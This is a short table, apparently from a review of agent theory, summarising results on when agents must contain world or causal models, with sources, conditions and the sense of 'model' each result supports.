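| A general agent contains enough information to predict the effects of its actions | Richens and colleagues, or Cifuentes if the agent randomises | Near-best success at many goals with several steps | Internal-state, with no particular form for the model |
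| An agent that adapts to changed environments has a causal model | Richens and Everitt (2024) | Success under a large enough set of changes | Internal-state, about causes |
| One can describe any good regulator as having a model | Virgo and colleagues | It stays within acceptable states, in a deterministic system with discrete steps | As-if |
| A particular brain or network uses a working model | An experiment on that brain or network | Its internal activity predicts what happens next, and altering that activity changes behaviour to match | Working-model |
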